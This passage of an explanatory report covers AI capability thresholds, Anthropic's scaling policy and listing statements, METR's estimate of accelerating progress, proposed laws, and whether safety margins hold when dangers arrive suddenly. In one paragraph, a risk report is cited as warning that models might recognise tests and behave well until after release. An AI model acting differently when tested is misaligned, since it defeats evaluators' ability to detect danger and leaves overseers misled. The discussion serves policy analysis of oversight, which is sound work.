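On 10 November Anthropic stated in documents for its stock-market listing that it had met the research threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that a day earlier the company had written that its newest model did not meet the threshold by itself. METR, which had reviewed an unredacted report, calculated from Anthropic's figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97 by the summer, just short of the doubling. METR thought it plausible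 that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind its November decision, so outsiders can't check them. Once the threshold is met, the policy requires more security research, closer monitoring and outside review, but not a pause.

A law could give these powers to different bodies. Under Amodei's proposal, a public agency would set capability thresholds, and regulators could block any model that exceeded one without a matching improvement in safety. Diario TI points out that he gives no values for the thresholds, and the advisers who estimate 2% and 12% would probably want different ones. Someone would also need the power to grant exceptions, since a rule without any could stop urgent work on a vaccine. Exceptions to the gain-of-function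 pause let nearly half of the projects continue.

### Dangers that arrive suddenly

A conditional rule needs enough time between the warning and the harm. Anthropic's first policy included a safety margin, meant to ensure that tests gave a warning while a model was still a factor of six short of the dangerous level in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, an example Anthropic uses, a sixfold margin lasts about ten months. If AI doubled the pace of progress, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and the margin would last about five months. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in October 2024 because it did not think the science of testing could support a precise figure.

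A margin of this kind does not help if a dangerous ability appears all at once. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limitations of its assessment that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. It also lists that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes, in which case a dangerous model might behave well until after its release. In November the company told investors that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration in its own progress only afterwards.

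Someone who expects a sudden jump therefore has a reason to want a restriction in place beforehand and to reject any rule that takes effect only after a test result, while someone who expects gradual progress has little reason to accept the drawbacks of an early restriction. Restricting first gives better protection against a sudden danger, but only if everyone able to do the work agrees to stop or someone can make them.
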